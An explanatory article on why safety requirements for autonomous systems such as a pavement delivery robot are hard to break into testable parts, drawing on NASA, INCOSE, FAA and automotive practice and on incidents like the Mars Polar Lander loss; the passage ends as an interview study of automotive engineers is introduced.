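# Breaking a safety requirement on an autonomous system into testable parts: why the number of cases explodes

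## What it means to make a safety requirement testable

A delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries parcels or meals along the pavement to people's doors. Suppose its maker requires it to bring the parcel to the address without harming anyone. Before the robot goes out on the street, somebody has to show that it meets this requirement. The usual way is to break the requirement into many narrower ones, test the robot against each, and argue that the results together show it meets the original one. This is hard for a machine that finds its own way through a city, because the right behaviour depends on combinations of circumstances, which multiply faster than anyone can list or test them.

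### Why nobody can test the sentence as it stands

A tester can't begin testing the robot's sentence without knowing which street to use, at what hour, and in what weather. The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions, and a condition as something measurable that indicates when the requirement applies. The robot's sentence has no conditions, so read literally, it applies on black ice at three in the morning as much as on a dry afternoon.

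The word "harming" also needs a definition. In the lawsuit behind KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant alleges that a Starship Technologies robot knocked her to the ground in a university garage in 2023. Any definition of harm would cover that. An accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the robot went onto the crossing against a red light, the driver of a city bus braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The bus operator said up to nine people were injured. The robot touched none of them, so a tester who counts only the people a robot runs into would have logged no harm, although Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, treats the robot as the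 cause. The definition also has to settle whether a robot harms a cyclist who swerves and stays upright, or a wheelchair user who has to go out into the road because the robot is in the way. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for the agency's engineers, lists "safe" as an unverifiable term, along with "adequate" and "user-friendly".

The word "anyone" is also a problem because it is an absolute. The summary sheet for the *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional body, has a rule against absolutes such as "all" and "never". The full text, INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), explains that an unachievable demand such as 100% reliability wastes time at best and leads to needlessly expensive designs at worst.

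Regulators have run into the same problem. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers might be able to meet this requirement, unlike "harm nobody", but it is no easier to measure, and "reasonable" is one of the vague adjectives that INCOSE tells writers to avoid.

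The sentence also doesn't say when testing can stop. A single injury would show that the robot is unsafe, but even ten thousand deliveries without one would not prove it safe, because the next delivery could still hurt someone. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the general point that proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist, which is far harder than proving that something does. The delivery half of the sentence has the opposite problem, because testers could pass the robot once it delivers but could never fail it. The sentence sets no deadline, so a robot still travelling after three hours is late but has not failed.

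### A condition, a response and a pass criterion

To decide whether a system passes, a tester needs to know when the requirement applies, what response to measure, and which results count as a pass. INCOSE recommends a sentence pattern that makes the writer state most of this: "when" and the condition, then the thing that must act, then "shall" and the action. INCOSE also treats the word "and" as a warning that one sentence may hold two requirements. The word "without" in the robot's sentence is a similar warning, so the writer should at least try to separate delivery from harm. The writer can then divide harm into running people over, tripping them, making a bus brake, and so on.

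Here is one fragment of the harm half, rewritten. The numbers are only for illustration.

> When an adult stands still in the robot's path on a dry, level pavement in daylight, the robot shall stop at least 1 metre from that adult.

The requirement also needs a pass criterion. The test team puts an adult-sized dummy on the pavement, sends the robot towards it at its top speed of 6 kilometres an hour, and measures the gap once the wheels stop. The robot passes if the gap is at least a metre in each of fifty runs. The number fifty has no basis in the requirement, and how many runs would be enough is a hard question. Two people who watch the same runs will now reach the same verdict, which they would not have done with "without harming anyone".

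The new sentence is testable, but it covers only one kind of person, standing still, in good light, on a good surface. It does not cover a child who steps out from behind a parked van, or the Tallinn bus. A robot could satisfy it by keeping the required metre from every pedestrian in the city and still drive out in front of a bus.

Putting a number on the whole requirement would avoid the narrowness, but the number can be impractical to check. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, gives the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. This requirement has a condition and a measurable limit, but a single vehicle driving twelve hours a day would need about 228 years to log a million hours. The group also points out that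 gathering the data on real roads means fielding an unverified system for a long time. Engineers therefore have to refine even a well-formed accident rate into something they can check before release.

The robot's original sentence is a high-level requirement, which states what the whole system must achieve or avoid. The sentence about the metre is a lower-level requirement, which is derived from a higher-level one and applies more narrowly, to a part, a function or a situation. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard calls them parent and child. Engineers derive the children in steps and record each link between parent and child, a practice known as flow-down.

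Measuring the gap to the dummy is verification, which means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements are right for the real use, including whether a metre is the right distance. INCOSE's summary sheet summarises the difference as "Did we build it right?" against "Did we build the right thing?" A blind pedestrian sweeps a long cane ahead, and a robot that stops at exactly a metre may be sitting where the cane lands. That robot would pass all fifty verification trials even though the requirement is wrong. Finding the error requires observing how people use pavements, not more measurements against the dummy. The Department of Defense guidebook accordingly defines validation as an assessment against the real need in the most realistic environment achievable.

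### What makes a system autonomous

A parcel sorter in a warehouse also moves parcels without harming anyone, and engineers can test it because they can predict more of what will happen. An autonomous system, as Leahy and colleagues define it, "is told what to achieve and the system itself decides how to achieve it", in circumstances that nobody can fully predict. They contrast this with a robot in an assembly plant, which may run by itself, and even intelligently, but in surroundings so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it does, including its decisions. They call that robot automated. Their distinction does not depend on intelligence, so a fairly simple machine can count as autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex environment.

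An older pair of definitions, in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), depends more on the machine than on its surroundings. It defines automation as predetermined responses to well-defined tasks, and autonomy as the capacity to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The two accounts agree about most machines, but Leahy and colleagues' version seems more useful for testing because it makes clear that the same hardware can change category when it moves. The delivery robot is close to automated in a closed corridor with a line on the floor, but it is autonomous on a public pavement. "Autonomous" has this sense from here on.

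A requirement must state the conditions under which it applies, but its writer cannot know all the conditions a robot will meet on a public pavement. The Department of Defense guidebook calls full prior knowledge "effectively impossible" when the requirement is written, and adds that behaviour desirable in some circumstances is often undesirable in others. For example, stopping dead is right when a pedestrian is standing in front of the robot, but a bad idea when the robot is halfway across a road.

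### Words for the circumstances

Makers begin by limiting what they promise to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they declare that the system should work. For the delivery robot, the domain might be the pavements and crossings of one city district between 7 am and 10 pm. The term comes from the car industry, whose definition, as Leahy and colleagues quote it, includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. It is now entering regulation too. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on a draft of the UN rules, lists defining the domain among the points that the draft emphasises. Leahy and colleagues would like to see the idea worked out for places other than roads, such as people's homes, where conditions vary in different ways.

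Any such domain contains many different situations, and testers need a way to list them. A factor is one aspect of the circumstances, such as the weather, the light, or who is in the robot's path. The levels of a factor are the values that testers distinguish, which for weather might be dry, rain, snow and fog. (These levels are unrelated to high-level and lower-level requirements.) A combination is one choice of level for every factor. The requirement about the metre fixes one combination, an adult in dry weather and daylight. A child in fog at dusk is another. Each new factor multiplies the number of combinations.

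A combination describes a single moment, but an accident unfolds over time. A scenario is a sequence of situations, including what other people and vehicles do. In Tallinn, the robot moved onto the crossing, then the bus driver braked, then the passengers fell. Without the order of events or the driver's reaction, a description of the accident would include little more than a robot, a bus and a red light.

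Coverage is the share of a defined set of things that the tests have reached. A team that lists four kinds of weather and three kinds of light has twelve combinations, and testing nine of them gives 75% coverage. The figure depends on what the team lists. If those tests were all on plain paving and the team then adds wet leaves and cobbles as surfaces, there are thirty-six combinations, and coverage falls to 25% even though the robot is as safe as before.

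### Whether passing every part means passing the whole

Suppose the team has derived several hundred lower-level requirements, each with a condition, a measurable response and a pass criterion, and the robot has passed every test. Does it follow that the robot will bring the parcel to the address without harming anyone?

Under the standard guidance, engineers using NASA's checklist check whether the functions in a specification are "necessary and together sufficient" for the system's goals, and INCOSE requires that a team be able to validate that its set of requirements will achieve the higher-level ones. For autonomous systems, Leahy and colleagues list checking whether requirements have been broken down correctly and completely among the problems that still need research.

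The answer can be no because the test plan is missing a case. Starship said the Tallinn robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. All three are ordinary on a city street. But a test plan whose factors are weather, light and person in the path doesn't include advertisements, so a robot could reach 100% coverage under that plan without ever facing one beside a traffic light. In its explanation, Starship didn't say whether it had tested that combination. The Department of Defense guidebook has a smaller example, a robot arm that must grasp a tool and avoid other objects. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts the order to grasp the tool, so the requirement lists the objects to avoid instead, but no list can include everything that might turn up on the bench.

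Even when no case is missing, every part can meet its own requirement while the robot breaks the overall one. For example, to keep a robot at least a metre from people, one team might have to build a camera system that reports a person within half a second of that person coming within 2 metres, and another team might have to build brakes that halt the robot within 0.6 metres of the command. Both systems pass on the test bench. But at 6 kilometres an hour, the robot rolls about 0.83 metres during the half second and another 0.6 while braking, so it stops roughly 0.57 metres from the person.

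That mistake is easy to fix once somebody adds up the distances, but others can't be fixed by addition. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that integrated systems can fail despite "fully functioning" components. For example, a communications device may interfere with a sensor, a navigation program may rely on an assumption about what the perception program can detect, or engineers may test a component only with ideal inputs and overestimate how well it will handle noisy ones. Leahy and colleagues also see a gap between the levels of description. "Stop ten feet from a pedestrian" describes behaviour on the street, while the requirements on the components concern sensor signals, decisions and motor commands. Showing that these requirements together guarantee the behaviour on the street is a problem in itself.

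When satisfying every part does not satisfy the whole requirement, a test of the whole robot can expose the fault, but only if someone runs it in circumstances where the mismatch matters. When a case is missing from the list, nobody has written a test for it that could fail, so the results look the same as they would if the list were complete.

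## How requirements are broken down in conventional engineering

Aircraft and spacecraft engineers have used flow-down for decades. Their methods include checks for cases that nobody listed and for parts that pass separately but fail together, the two faults just described. NASA publishes its procedure in a systems engineering handbook. The delivery robot's brakes are a convenient example of the procedure because stopping a small vehicle is ordinary engineering, unlike knowing when to stop.

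### From a need to a number

Engineers start by finding out who has a stake in the product and how those people will use it. According to *Stakeholder Expectations Definition*, a chapter of NASA's handbook, they usually do this by writing scenarios of use. The robot's stakeholders include the customer, who wants a hot lunch, and pedestrians, who need the robot to stop before it reaches them.

The next step is to turn each need into an obligation on the product. *System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, gives the example of a coffee maker. The user needs it to stop heating at the chosen temperature, so the coffee maker "shall stop the heating function" once it reaches that temperature. The wording hardly changes, but someone now has to set the temperatures. "Warm", for instance, means 96°C, give or take two degrees, a figure taken from consumer surveys and safety regulations.

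One need often turns into several requirements. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition* gives the example of a controller that tilts a rocket engine to steer the vehicle. At first, the requirement is that it "shall provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes", which nobody could build from or test. Engineers replace this with four measurable requirements, each with a tolerance. The controller shall tilt the engine by up to 9 degrees, at up to 5 degrees per second, with a force of 40,000 pounds and a frequency response of 20 hertz.

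Reviewers then check whether the requirements are technically correct, feasible and verifiable, and whether the stakeholders accept them. NASA also wants engineers to record the reason for each requirement. For the robot's one-metre gap from pedestrians, the record might show that someone picked a metre because it was a round number, and a reviewer who knew about long canes could then challenge it.

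### Dividing the work among the parts

To stop for a pedestrian, the robot has to detect the person, estimate the distance, decide to brake, and brake. Engineers call this kind of list a functional breakdown. Following NASA's *Logical Decomposition*, they describe each function by its inputs and outputs, the ways it can fail, the consequences of failure, and its interfaces with other functions. They then break it into smaller functions until a team can design each one.

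A requirement can be broken down in more than one way. One team might detect people with a camera, and another with a laser scanner and a soft bumper. NASA acknowledges that the result is "highly dependent on the creativity, skills, and experience of the engineers". Two competent teams can therefore derive different lists of sub-requirements from the same requirement, and each must rely on its own judgement that its list is complete.

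The next step is allocation, which means assigning each requirement to the parts that help meet it. When a requirement contains a quantity, the parts may have to share it, which Katz and colleagues call budgeting. The camera and brakes described earlier needed a budget. If the camera system must report a person at 2 metres and the robot must stop 1 metre away, the two parts have 1 metre to share. The brakes use 0.6 metres, leaving 0.4 for the camera system, and at 6 kilometres an hour the robot covers that in 0.24 seconds. The camera team's half second was therefore too long. The shares also depend on each other. If the brake supplier later asks for 0.7 metres, the camera system's time falls to 0.18 seconds.

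Design choices create further requirements. If the team chooses a camera, for example, it must keep rain off the lens, even though the customer never asked for that. Engineers call a requirement that comes from the chosen design, and not from any requirement above it, a derived requirement. Derived requirements can outnumber the customer's own. Maheve (2026), in *Safety Requirements Management Process in Aero-space System Design*, writes that a single complex unit on an aircraft may have thousands. Maheve adds that in hardware and software they have no link to any higher-level requirement, so an engineer who works down from the top of the list can't tell when one is missing.

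### Links, tests and reassembly

Engineers record the links between requirements so they can trace any requirement up to its parent or down to its children. NASA's *Requirements Management* calls for an explanation when a requirement has no parent. The requirement may legitimately come from a design choice. If it doesn't, either the links are wrong or the requirement is "gold plating" that the team should delete. If a parent has no children, no part is responsible for meeting it.

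It is harder to check whether the children together cover everything in the parent. NASA wants somebody independent to judge this where possible, and to add requirements if the children fall short. In its software guidance, NASA tells engineers to validate the whole set of requirements against its parents at each level before moving down to the next. Engineers can't judge coverage from the links alone, because the camera and brake requirements could both have had perfect links to the one-metre requirement and still not have fitted together.

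Each requirement also needs a verification method, and NASA's *Product Verification* describes four:

- Inspection means looking at the product, for example to check that a safety pin has a red flag with the right words on it.
- Demonstration means showing that the product can do something, such as having a pilot reach every control in a mock-up cockpit.
- Analysis means calculating or simulating the result, usually because the finished product does not exist yet.
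- Testing means operating the product under controlled conditions and collecting detailed measurements. It takes the most resources.

For the robot, an engineer might inspect the reflectors, calculate the stopping distance on a wet slope, and test the gap to the dummy.

The team then builds the system from the bottom up. Under NASA's *Product Integration*, engineers check each component before fitting it into the next larger assembly. For a robot, they would test the camera and the brakes separately, then connect them on a bench, then install them. Engineers often draw the whole procedure as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right, so that each test is level with the requirement it checks. NASA recommends finishing, where practical, with end-to-end tests, which run complete operating scenarios on as much of the real system as possible.

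### How aviation adds a budget for failure

Civil aviation has a second flow-down for safety, which begins with what could go wrong. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), a set of recommended practices known as ARP4754B, describes the general process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), AC 25.1309-1B, explains how a manufacturer can satisfy the safety rule for the systems of large aircraft. The circular is voluntary guidance, but the rule is binding.

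Engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or misbehaved. They grade each failure condition by severity, and the grade determines how often it is allowed to occur. A major failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, can occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours on average. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous one, which might kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

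The figure of one in a billion comes from a flow-down. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they set the limit for all systems together at one per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed under this limit was impractical. Instead, they assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service, but it warns engineers not to treat it as a target for the accident rate.

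Carmakers use a related method under the standard ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For a hazard such as the brakes coming on hard at motorway speed, engineers write a safety goal, here that the car shall not brake hard without a valid command. They grade the goal from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how bad the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could control it. They then derive hardware and software requirements from the goal. Engineers may divide a strict goal between two redundant parts with lower grades, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent.

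### Why the budget depends on independence

Suppose that losing all control of an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that pitch its nose up and down, would be catastrophic. The designers install two channels, either of which can move the elevators alone, so the aircraft loses control only if both fail. In this simplified example, every flight lasts an hour and both channels are working at the start. If the channels fail independently, and each has a probability *p* of failing during the hour, the probability that both fail is *p* × *p*. To meet the target:

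*p* × *p* = 1 in 1,000,000,000, so *p* ≈ 3.2 in 100,000

Each channel may therefore fail about once in 32,000 hours. A supplier can test for that rate or estimate it from the record of similar equipment, but nobody could do either for one failure in a billion hours. Redundancy is attractive because it lets engineers support a claim about very rare events with evidence about fairly common ones.

Now suppose that 1% of channel failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fluid leak that reaches the wiring of each. The probability of losing both in this way is:

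0.01 × 3.2 in 100,000 = 3.2 in 10,000,000

That is about 320 times the target. The independent failures add about one in a billion, which hardly affects the total. The 1% is only for illustration, and real figures depend on the design.

If 1% of failures still share a cause, recovering the lost safety through better channels means making each one about 320 times as reliable as before, so that it fails only once in 10 million hours. Alternatively, engineers could reduce the shared portion to less than one failure in 32,000. But a channel that fails once in 32,000 hours would then need about a billion hours of operation to produce one shared failure, so no team could measure whether it had succeeded.

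Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that the two channels fail independently. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent. Under that definition, the leak breaks the rule against catastrophic single failures, and the design is unacceptable regardless of the calculated probability. The FAA asks for three kinds of study, covering equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect both channels. Maheve describes how engineers turn the results into further requirements listing the hardware that must operate independently.

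The FAA also lists requirements errors as a possible common cause of failures. If two teams build separate channels from the same wrong requirement, both channels will do the wrong thing at the same time, even if their wires are far apart.

Hidden failures also change the calculation. Suppose the second channel can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, the chance that it has already failed is about 3%. The rate at which the aircraft loses both channels is then about one in a million per hour, a thousand times the target. Where engineers can't eliminate a hidden failure, one method the FAA accepts is to multiply its hourly rate by the number of hours it can stay hidden, and keep the result to no more than 1 in 1,000. Even at that limit, the aircraft meets the target only if the other channel fails no more than about once in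 a million hours.

### A requirement that went missing

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because of a gap in the requirements. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut down the descent engines. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, tests showed that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software treated any signal that lasted two consecutive readings as a touchdown, and most of the false signals could last that long. When the software began to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the surface, it would have shut down the engines immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The review board found the evidence compelling, but had no flight data to confirm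 it.

Engineers knew about the false signal, so the fault lay in how they passed that knowledge on. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify that the software was immune to such signals. According to an account in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, however, the software did have a requirement to ignore the signals, but the requirement didn't describe them, and the designers didn't understand its purpose. Checking the links might not have exposed the problem in either case, because no parent requirement would show that a derived requirement was missing, and a vague requirement can still have all the right links.

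The fault was also at an interface. The sensors behaved as usual and the software responded to touchdown signals as its designers intended, but the combination was dangerous. A test of the whole landing system should have caught this, but the engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly for the test, so the false signals did not show up. According to NASA's record, they corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test of the legs.

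Maheve describes more routine forms of this problem in aerospace companies. Safety engineers often join a project after others have settled the design, and then find gaps that are expensive to fix. Sometimes several safety requirements concern the same function, and engineers lose track of which ones the design has to satisfy. Maheve recommends involving safety engineers earlier and holding formal reviews at every step. Both would probably help, but a reviewer still has to think of the missing requirement.

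### What has to be true for the method to work

Flow-down has worked well in aviation partly because most of the hazards in an aircraft's safety assessment are failures of parts or functions, which engineers can list. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but it can go wrong in only a few ways that matter: it gives a false alert, gives misleading information, or stops predicting. A short list also makes the budget workable. If an aircraft had a hundred thousand catastrophic failure conditions instead of a hundred, each one's share would be one in a trillion flight hours.

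Even in aviation, failure probabilities do not account for design errors. The FAA does not count an error in a requirement as a failure, although it may cause one. Engineers once looked for such errors by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple systems. The FAA says that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers instead follow a disciplined development process, with stricter checks where an error could do more damage. For software, these checks include rules about how much of the code the tests must exercise. The process gives some confidence that engineers have found the errors, but it does not give the probability that any remain.

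The method also needs interfaces that engineers can specify. For each interface, they record what crosses the boundary, such as a voltage, a force or a message, and its characteristics. Some also agree on a contract between the two sides. The FAA accepts separate safety assessments for separate systems if the interfaces are "relatively few and simple", and warns that the task may become more complex as the number of interfaces grows.

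It also helps that most parts have much the same job whatever is happening around them. The channel that moves the elevators has to follow the pilot's command in rain or sunshine, over a city or an ocean. Weather can make the job harder, but it rarely changes the right response. The FAA's list of ready-made probabilities for the circumstances of a flight has only 22 entries, among them strong crosswinds, a rejected take-off and a fire in a lavatory. The list is not exhaustive, but engineers can do much of their analysis with it.

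The FAA already makes exceptions where circumstances matter more. Emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment are exempt from the usual failure analysis because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine their probability. The FAA says it "has not been able to define appropriate scenarios" for showing compliance, so it requires particular design features or proof of reliability instead. Certain brake failures are exempt for a similar reason, and because another rule already limits how much they can lengthen the stopping distance. These exemptions seem especially relevant to the delivery robot, since conditions on a busy pavement vary more like those in an evacuation than those in level flight.

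Finally, an aircraft has a trained crew. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on pilots to deal with a failure if the pilots will recognise the warning and can respond in time without exceptional skill or an excessive workload. It doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so the analysis assumes that pilots correctly perform any action that meets these conditions. Pilots also handle situations that no procedure covers, but the failure budget doesn't include that help. A delivery robot has no pilot on board, so unless a remote operator can step in quickly enough, its designers have to write requirements for everything they could have left to a pilot's judgement.

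## Why "reach the goal and stay safe" does not break down the same way

Flow-down works for the delivery robot's brakes, but its designers also have to derive requirements for the decision to brake, and they have trouble at the first step.

### Delivery and safety pull against each other

The requirement "bring the parcel to the address without harming anyone" splits naturally into delivery and safety, but a useless robot could satisfy either half alone. If separate teams tested the two halves, a robot left switched off could pass every safety test, because a robot that never moves harms almost no one. The delivery tests could be passed by a robot that never stops for anybody.

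No company would build either one, but a milder version of the conflict comes up on ordinary trips. Suppose the robot is 60 centimetres wide and must keep a metre away from people. To get past someone who takes up half a metre at the edge of the pavement, it needs at least 2.1 metres of width. If the pavement is 2 metres wide and somebody is standing there waiting for a bus, the robot can't pass until they move. Reducing the gap to 30 centimetres would let it through, but would leave less room if the person stepped back. The safety team would prefer the larger gap and the delivery team the smaller one, so they have to set it together.

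The same conflict can occur within a single component. The camera software has to classify a shape ahead as a person or a bin bag. If its designers make the robot stop when there is even a slight chance that the shape is a person, it will keep stopping for rubbish and lunch will arrive cold. If they require more certainty, it will sometimes fail to stop for a person. One setting controls both kinds of error, so the designers can't treat it as part of the safety requirement alone.

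Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, use "permissiveness" to mean how free a system is to operate without breaking its safety constraints. An absolute guarantee of safety can leave very little permissiveness. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that must never hit the car in front, anywhere and at any time. Because the car in front might be a racing car with exceptional brakes, the self-driving car would have to stay extremely far behind every vehicle it followed. Designers instead assume a "reasonable and foreseeable" limit on how hard other cars brake, and that assumption sets the balance between safety and usefulness. A safety requirement on following distance therefore already includes a decision about how much usefulness to give up.

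Engineers of conventional systems face such conflicts too. An aircraft is safest when it isn't flying, and stronger brakes are usually heavier. But they can normally choose a compromise during design and write it down as a number. The robot's maker could do the same at the top level by allowing, say, at most one injury per million deliveries and requiring 95% of parcels to arrive within 45 minutes. Those two numbers would rule out both of the useless robots, but they would not determine whether the robot should squeeze past the person at the bus stop, because the right compromise there depends on how wide the pavement is, who is waiting, and how soon the bus will come.

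### Rules with too much detail or too little

A requirement for the robot's behaviour therefore has to include the circumstances. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, complete requirements must specify both the available actions and the circumstances in which each one is right or wrong. Instructions for people can leave most of this out, because people supply the unstated assumptions themselves. For example, a human courier told to keep away from passers-by will still walk up to the customer.

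The guidebook's example is the robot arm mentioned earlier, which must not touch objects but must grasp a tool. Similarly, the delivery robot must keep a metre from people but also hand a parcel to one at the door. Making an exception for the customer doesn't work if the robot identifies customers by a code typed on its lid, because the customer has to come within a metre to type it. An exception for anyone who approaches the robot at the delivery address would also cover a toddler who wanders up just as the robot is about to leave.

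According to the guidebook, attempts like these often end in one of two ways. In the first, systems engineers add detail until the autonomy designer has nothing left to decide. These engineers lack expertise in autonomy, so their requirements are likely to contradict each other, as with touching and grasping, and to contain loopholes, as with the toddler. In the second, the engineers remove every statement about behaviour as "untestable" or "not specific enough", until only the highest-level requirement remains. The designer then has to guess what the robot should do at a bus stop, and the testers have no agreed answer to check its behaviour against.

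According to the guidebook, requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but requirements for autonomous behaviour often are not.

### No detection distance is right by itself

Some requirements look like ordinary engineering and still depend on the circumstances. "The camera system shall detect a person at 5 metres" contains a number and suggests an obvious test. Whether 5 metres is enough depends on how far the robot travels before it stops:

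stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The first term is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. "Braking" here means how much speed the robot loses each second. Take a larger, faster model that uses cycle lanes and travels at 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres an hour. It reacts in half a second. On dry ground it brakes at 5 m/s², but on ice it manages only 1 m/s²:

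Dry ground: 5 × 0.5 + 25 ÷ (2 × 5) = 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 metres

Ice: 5 × 0.5 + 25 ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 metres

On dry ground, the robot stops just in time for a person 5 metres away. On ice, it hits that person at about 4.5 metres per second, hardly slower than it was going before. To stop within 5 metres on ice, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 2.7 metres per second. Other changes in the conditions also matter:

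| Conditions | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|
| Dry and level, 5 m/s, reaction in 0.5 s | 5 m |
| The same, but reaction in 0.9 s | 7 m |
| Ice, level, 5 m/s, reaction in 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The same ice on a 5% downhill slope | about 27 m |
| Ice, level, 2.7 m/s, reaction in 0.5 s | 5 m |

The requirement on the camera system therefore depends on the robot's speed, which the planning software chooses. The right speed depends on the surface, which another sensor must identify. The camera and brakes also depended on each other in the earlier one-metre budget, but the engineers could agree on their shares once, whereas here the shares change along the route. Cutting the reaction time by a quarter of a second saves 1.25 metres on either surface, which is a quarter of the stopping distance on dry ground but only a twelfth on ice.

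The reaction time isn't constant either. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which also adds a reaction distance to a braking distance, cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for self-driving cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California. The standard deviation was 0.54 seconds, and reactions could take as long as 8 seconds when the system disengaged. Reaction time also depends on the algorithms and the onboard computing power, so a software update that recognises people more accurately could lengthen the stopping distance if it runs more slowly.

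One option is to design for the worst surface. Koopman and colleagues doubt that this would produce a vehicle people want to use, because the safe distance is so much longer on an icy hill than on a flat, dry road. On an icy 10% downhill slope, gravity would almost cancel the cycle-lane robot's braking. A robot designed for that case would never set off, just like the safety team's switched-off robot.

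Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions into many small domains and proving a safe distance for each. This removes the need for a single worst case, but the vehicle then has to identify which domain it is in. Like ice, wet brakes and worn tyres lengthen the stop, and turning uses up some of the tyres' grip. The conditions can also change during a stop. If the cycle-lane robot brakes for 1.25 metres on dry ground and then meets ice, it needs 10 metres in total, twice the distance it needed when it started to brake.

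They also found that the formula they were studying, part of a safety model used on Intel and Mobileye's test cars, misses a case. The formula compares where two cars stop after both brake hard. If the rear car has better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be safely behind the front car's even though the two cars would have collided before stopping.

### What counts as reasonable

When people make the decisions, everyone expects them to act reasonably, and nobody has to spell out what that means. Leahy and colleagues argue that an action can be obviously reasonable to a person and still be very hard to state as a set of requirements. If people were lined up across the pavement outside a bakery, a courier would say "excuse me" and walk through. If the same number of people were standing outside a church beside a hearse, the courier would probably wait or cross the street. To write this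 as a requirement, engineers would have to describe how the two scenes differ using things the robot can detect.

Leahy and colleagues also point out that an autonomous system affects many more parties than engineers are used to considering, from users to bystanders to regulators. Engineers have always had to respect the law and social expectations, but they could usually do so during design. The delivery robot, unlike a parcel sorter, can offend mourners. Its compliance depends on what it decides in each situation, so engineers have to turn these expectations into requirements on its behaviour.

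Even the nouns in such requirements are hard to define. Robots and self-driving cars usually recognise people with machine learning software, which learns from labelled examples instead of following definitions written by engineers. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of research on requirements for such software, describes "pedestrian" as "an inherently unspecifiable concept". A definition might cover an adult walking along the pavement but leave doubt about a child on a scooter, someone kneeling to tie a shoelace, or a person pushing a bicycle.

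In practice, the people who label the training pictures supply the definition, and they aren't always consistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average 81% of their labels matched. People are probably more consistent about pedestrians than about web pages, but a written definition would have to settle the doubtful cases.

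A percentage target for recognition also ignores how dangerous each miss is. Shahbeigi and Hawkins observe that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. Similarly, "the camera system shall detect 99.9% of pedestrians" gives equal weight to someone on the far pavement and someone directly in front of the robot, even though the robot's safety depends on which people it misses.

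### What engineers say about the breakdown

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked people in the car industry how they deal with these problems. A perception system is the sensors and software that detect what is around the car. The researchers held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people from five companies, including software developers, test engineers, data scientists and a safety engineer. They then discussed their findings at a workshop of about 20 people, many of whom they had interviewed.

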